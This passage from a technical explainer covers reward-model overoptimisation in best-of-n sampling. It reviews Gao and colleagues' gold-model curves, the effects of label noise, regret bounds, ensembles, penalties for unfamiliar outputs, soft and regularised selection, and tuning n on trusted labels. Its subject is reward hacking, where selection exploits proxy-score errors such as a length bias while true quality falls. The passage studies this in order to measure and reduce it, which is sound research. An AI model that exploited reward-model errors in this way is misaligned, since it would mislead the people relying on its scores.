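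Gao and colleagues expect that errors on outputs unlike the training data cause most of the declines they measured. Their example is the length shortcut described earlier, which fails when selection finds answers far beyond the lengths at which longer answers were better. In other experiments with the same setup, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

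### The gold-model experiment

Human labels for so many outputs would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the output with the higher gold score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these comparisons, then used them to select among the outputs of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters.

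As n grew, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference model, this curve fitted the change in the gold score:

gold score = d(a - bd)

The coefficient a describes the initial gain, and b describes how quickly errors overtake it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the results well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve d(a - b log d) fitted better. Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further from the reference model than best-of-n did for a similar change in the gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard the two methods optimise.

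Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores declined more slowly. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't improve it. A larger language model (6 billion parameters) gained less from selection because its outputs were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

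The smooth curve is an average over many prompts. Gao and colleagues also list the answers that a reward model with 12 million parameters selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer | Score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | -0.19 | -0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | -0.34 |
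| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer, so its scores are an imperfect substitute for human judgment. The experiment measures how far the smaller models depart from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to carry over to human raters.

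### Where the curve peaks

The curve is highest at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). For example, with invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.3, the peak is at d = 1.67, which is a KL divergence of 2.78. The best-of-n formula gives an n of about 43 for that divergence.

| n | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 0.16 |

The peak is broad because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Best-of-16 reaches 96 percent of the maximum with just over a third of the samples used at the peak.

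The best n, however, is very sensitive to b. If b doubles to 0.6, the best n falls from 43 to about 4, and using 43 candidates would cancel the entire gain. If b halves to 0.15, the best n rises to about 180,000. A value of n that works with one reward model may therefore be far too high for another.

### Label noise and later measurements

Gao and colleagues trained on labels without mistakes, but real annotators often disagree. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2023 experiment by Dubois and others, best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16 when 25 percent of the labels were wrong. The paper describes 25 percent as the level of disagreement in real preference data. For two evenly matched outputs, a 25 percent chance of reversal cuts the information a verdict carries about the score gap to a quarter,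 which is similar to discarding three quarters of the comparisons.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with publicly available models and up to 12,500 candidates. They had difficulty seeing a decline without label noise, but saw one clearly with 25 percent label noise. They also trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. Only some overoptimised, and their losses on held-out comparisons did not predict which. The model with the highest loss did not overoptimise. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss are equally robust, but given these later results, a developer shouldn't rely on that loss to choose n.

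Later measurements show that the damage depends heavily on the reward model. In 2025, Aminian and colleagues compared a strong and a weak reward model for selecting among outputs of a one-billion-parameter language model, and used a judge model to measure quality. Quality declined at large n only with the weak reward model.

Ichihara and colleagues compared best-of-128 with a randomly chosen candidate, using another reward model as the gold standard. On prompts that tested harmlessness, the random candidate won 7 percent of the time when best-of-128 used a good reward model. When it used a reward model whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.09 with the gold scores, the random candidate won 53 percent of the time, so selection was slightly worse than choosing at random.

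In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the decline on questions with known answers, so they didn't need a gold model. They used a language model with 3 billion parameters and an older reward model from the OpenAssistant project. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, many outside mathematics.

| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
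|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On GSM8K, two newer reward models from the Skywork family showed the same rise and fall. The MATH-500 accuracies are far below those in the best-of-n study described earlier. Some of the errors may come from answers that did not follow the required format, in which case the accuracies would measure formatting as well as mathematics.

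All these experiments used language models with at most 7 billion parameters. They show that overoptimisation still occurs with reward models in current research, but they don't show at what n it would begin in a leading commercial system.

### Coverage and regret

More comparisons may not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which choosing the output with the highest fitted score has a fixed expected loss, however much data the researchers collect. In the running example, suppose raters compare A, B and C with one another thousands of times, but compare a fourth answer, D, with C only once. D has a true score of -1, so it has a 27 percent chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, its best-fitting score is as high as the method allows, and the system returns D. More comparisons among A, B and C would not change this 27 percent risk.

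Zhu and colleagues prove that a pessimistic method, which lowers scores more when they are more uncertain, avoids the fixed loss in their case. In the example, it would return A because A's high score is based on thousands of comparisons and D's on only one.

The same problem affects reward models, whose training data contain few examples of rare outputs. Best-of-n returns one of n samples, so it can make any output at most n times as likely. The average squared error on selected outputs is therefore at most n times the average on all outputs. If the average squared error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error on selected outputs could be as large as 0.4 at n = 16 and could cover the whole scale at n = 100. According to Khalaf and colleagues, Audrey Huang and others proved in 2025 that best-of-n does overoptimise at large n.

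Aminian and colleagues derive limits on regret, the difference in expected true quality between always returning the best possible output and using a given selection rule. Their limits depend on coverage, which measures how likely the reference model is to produce the outputs that matter. Let C_score be 1 divided by the reference model's total probability for the top-scoring outputs, and C_true be the same for the truly best outputs. If the reference model produces a top-scoring output once in 100 samples, C_score is 100. With e for the largest error on any output and R for the maximum score, the limit for best-of-n is:

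regret ≤ e(√C_score + √C_true) + 2R √(½ log(1 + (C_score - 1)/n))

The term with n reflects the risk of not sampling a top-scoring output, and it shrinks as n grows. The term with e comes from errors in the scores, and sampling more candidates doesn't remove it. Both terms are smaller when good outputs are common.

These limits are too loose for choosing n in practice. Suppose both values of C are 100, the maximum score is 1 and the largest error is only 0.01. At n = 1,000, the limit on regret is 0.63. At n = 16, it is 2.19, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1 on this scale.

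For soft best-of-n, the limit replaces the largest error with an average that gives extra weight to large errors, and adds t log C_true to account for choosing randomly. This lowers the limit when a few outputs have very large errors and most have small ones. A lower limit doesn't prove better performance, but Aminian and colleagues found that soft best-of-n reduced the decline with their weak reward model.

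Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded measure of quality, the expected true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. If so, it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The claim is too general. Suppose an output is good if its score is between the 50th and 80th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good output 30 percent of the time at n = 1, 39 percent at n = 2, 3 percent at n = 20 and 63 percent at n = 1,000, so the success rate rises, falls and rises again. The claim does hold for best-of-n if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. That is plausible for an average over many prompts, but less so for a single prompt. In the riddle example, the gold score of the selected answer also rose, fell and rose again.

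### Ensembles

If several reward models make different mistakes, an output that one of them overrates will often get lower scores from the others. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean score
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, with λ = 0.5 in the main tests of best-of-n

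Suppose the five models give A scores of 5, 3, 2, 0 and 0, and B scores of 1.2, 1.1, 1, 0.9 and 0.8. A has the higher mean, 2 against 1, but both cautious methods return B. B's minimum is 0.8 against A's 0, and the variance penalty lowers A's score to 0.2 but B's only to 0.99.

With 25 percent label noise and n = 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the gold score by about 75 percent over the average single model. Without noise, the improvement was about 30 percent. With noisy labels, the gold score still declined at large n when outputs were selected by the ensemble's mean score, but not when they were selected by its lowest or penalised score.

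The ensembles' win rates against single reward models, also with noisy labels, suggest that averaging supplied most of the benefit.

| Parameters per reward model | Mean | Mean with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |

Using an ensemble means training several reward models and scoring each candidate with all of them, although four or five models were enough to get most of the gain. The scores also need a common zero, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. If one of five models scored every candidate 10 points lower than the others did, the lowest score would always come from that model, and the other four would not affect the choice. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt removes this problem.

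Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. The five models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same comparisons. If raters consistently preferred long answers, all five would probably learn to overrate length, and their scores would differ little.

### Penalties for unfamiliar outputs

Yu and colleagues detect unusual outputs directly. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The prediction should be accurate for responses like those in training and poor for others, so the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each score. Training the small network requires prompts and sampled responses but no labels. At answer time, the penalty takes about as much computation as another scoring pass.

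The table gives accuracy at n = 512. The network learned only from responses to GSM8K questions.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Score with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the combined method also beat the reward model's best accuracy at any n. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty worked better without the reward model. The penalty reduced the harm from the reward model's scores but could not make them useful.

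The method penalizes unfamiliar responses, so it relies on familiar ones being better, which is often true of school mathematics with a fixed answer format. In one example, a long, wrong solution that ignored the format had the highest score among 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another question, a short, correct solution rose from 976th to first. The same penalty could reject the best poem or a correct proof for being unusual.

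What the small network learns to predict also matters. When Yu and colleagues trained it to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was at most 74.9 percent. More powerful predictors worked slightly worse for selection than lightweight ones, probably because they also predicted unusual responses well.

### Regularised best-of-n

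Regularised best-of-n adds a term to each score to favour outputs closer to what the reference model normally produces. Ichihara and colleagues tested several versions.

The version based on KL divergence adds β log p(y) to the score, where p(y) is the reference model's probability for the whole output. Each additional token multiplies p(y) by another factor below one, so this version favours short answers regardless of quality. Another version penalises a candidate according to its average embedding distance from the other candidates. A third subtracts β divided by the number of tokens, which favours longer answers.

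The table gives win rates against ordinary best-of-128 on the harmlessness prompts. Each of the four columns is a reward model, with the rank correlation between its scores and the gold scores in brackets. The "most typical" method returns the candidate most similar to the others, without using the scores.

| Method | SHP-Large (0.09) | SHP-XL (0.14) | OASST (0.37) | RM-Mistral-7B (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
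| Random candidate | 52.7% | 46.3% | 26.7% | 7.1% |
| Most typical | 57.4% | 50.7% | 40.8% | 14.8% |
| KL term | 46.9% | 40.4% | 48.2% | 47.4% |
| Distance term | 62.2% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.9% |
| Length term | 54.8% | 54.2% | 52.2% | 51.6% |

The distance term helped most when the reward model was poor and made no difference when it was good. The length term gave small gains throughout, but the gold standard was also a reward model and may have favoured long answers. The KL term did worse than ordinary best-of-n in all four columns, even though the researchers had chosen its β on separate prompts.

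Each version needs a set of prompts with trusted scores. The best β for the distance term ranged from 0.0001 to 20 across the tests, so a developer can't rely on a published value.

Ichihara and colleagues also tested a randomised KL method, which picks a candidate at random, weighted by both its score and its probability under the reference model. It won only 5.5 percent of the time with RM-Mistral-7B. One likely reason is that the candidates were already sampled from the reference model, so weighting them by probability counted it twice.

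### Soft weights

Soft best-of-n limits how far selection can favour any one output. From the analysis by Aminian and colleagues, it can multiply an output's probability by at most

n / (1 + (n - 1) exp(-R/t))

where scores lie between 0 and R. With R = 1 and a temperature of 0.5, the limit is 5.3 at n = 16 and 7.3 at n = 1,000. Best-of-n can multiply the probability by 16 and 1,000.

This protection depends on the range of the scores, and Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed maximum. In the earlier example, one output in 1,000 scored 10 although its quality was -2. If such an output appears once among 1,000 candidates, soft best-of-n at temperature 1 returns it about 93 percent of the time.

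Replacing scores with percentiles, as Khalaf and colleagues do, restores the limit but makes soft best-of-n very similar to ordinary best-of-n with fewer candidates. At temperature 0.1, the expected percentile of the selected output approaches 90 as n grows, compared with 91 for best-of-10, and neither method multiplies any output's probability by more than about 10. A developer who samples 1,000 candidates and selects at this temperature therefore gains almost nothing from the last 990.

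Khalaf and colleagues found results that fit this reasoning. They trained reward models on noisy labels from a gold model, in a setup close to that of Coste and colleagues, and found that tuning either the temperature or n avoided the decline. In a more artificial test, scores were exact except among the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. Once n reached about 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature selected responses with around 10 percent higher true quality than best-of-n did with the same number of candidates.

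### Tuning n or temperature on trusted labels

A developer can also measure output quality at different selection strengths and stop increasing the strength before quality falls. This requires labels more reliable than the reward model's scores, for example from people, a program that checks answers, or a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use.

One labelled pool of N outputs per prompt is enough to estimate the expected quality of best-of-n for every n up to N. Gao et al. and Coste et al. both used this method. It sorts the outputs for each prompt from lowest to highest score. The output in position i has the highest score in a fraction C(i-1, n-1) / C(N, n) of all sets of n outputs, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The estimate is the average of the trusted labels, weighted by these fractions.

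In the running example, suppose trusted labels give A a quality of 1, B a quality of 2 and C a quality of 0, so the reward model wrongly ranks A above B. A single sample has an expected quality of 1. Best-of-2 selects A from two of the three possible pairs and B from the other, so its expected quality is 1.33. Best-of-3 always selects A, which lowers the quality back to 1. The best choice in this example is n = 2, but choosing n in practice would require results from many prompts.

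Khalaf and colleagues automate the search with HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the setting where the quality curve stops rising. For soft best-of-n, this is the temperature at which higher percentiles no longer correlate with higher true quality among the selected outputs. If the curve has several turning points, the algorithm could stop at the wrong one, so plotting the estimates for a range of settings is safer.

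The number of labels needed depends on how precisely the developer wants to locate the peak. On the invented curve with a = 1 and b = 0.3, suppose the difference in quality between the outputs selected at two settings has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. For the expected difference to be twice its standard error, the developer would need about 6,000 prompts to show that n = 64 is better than n = 16, and about 130 to show that n = 1,000 is worse than n = 43. A modest set of labels can therefore rule out a harmful n, and a developer who can't separate two smaller values loses little quality by choosing the smaller one, which takes less compute.

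Tuning n gives one value for all prompts, though the best value may differ between them. The result also depends on the reward model, the language model and the mix of prompts, so a developer has to tune again when any of these changes. Sometimes the best value is n = 1. With SHP-Large on the harmlessness prompts, a developer with trusted labels would have found that returning a random candidate was slightly better than returning the highest-scoring of 128.
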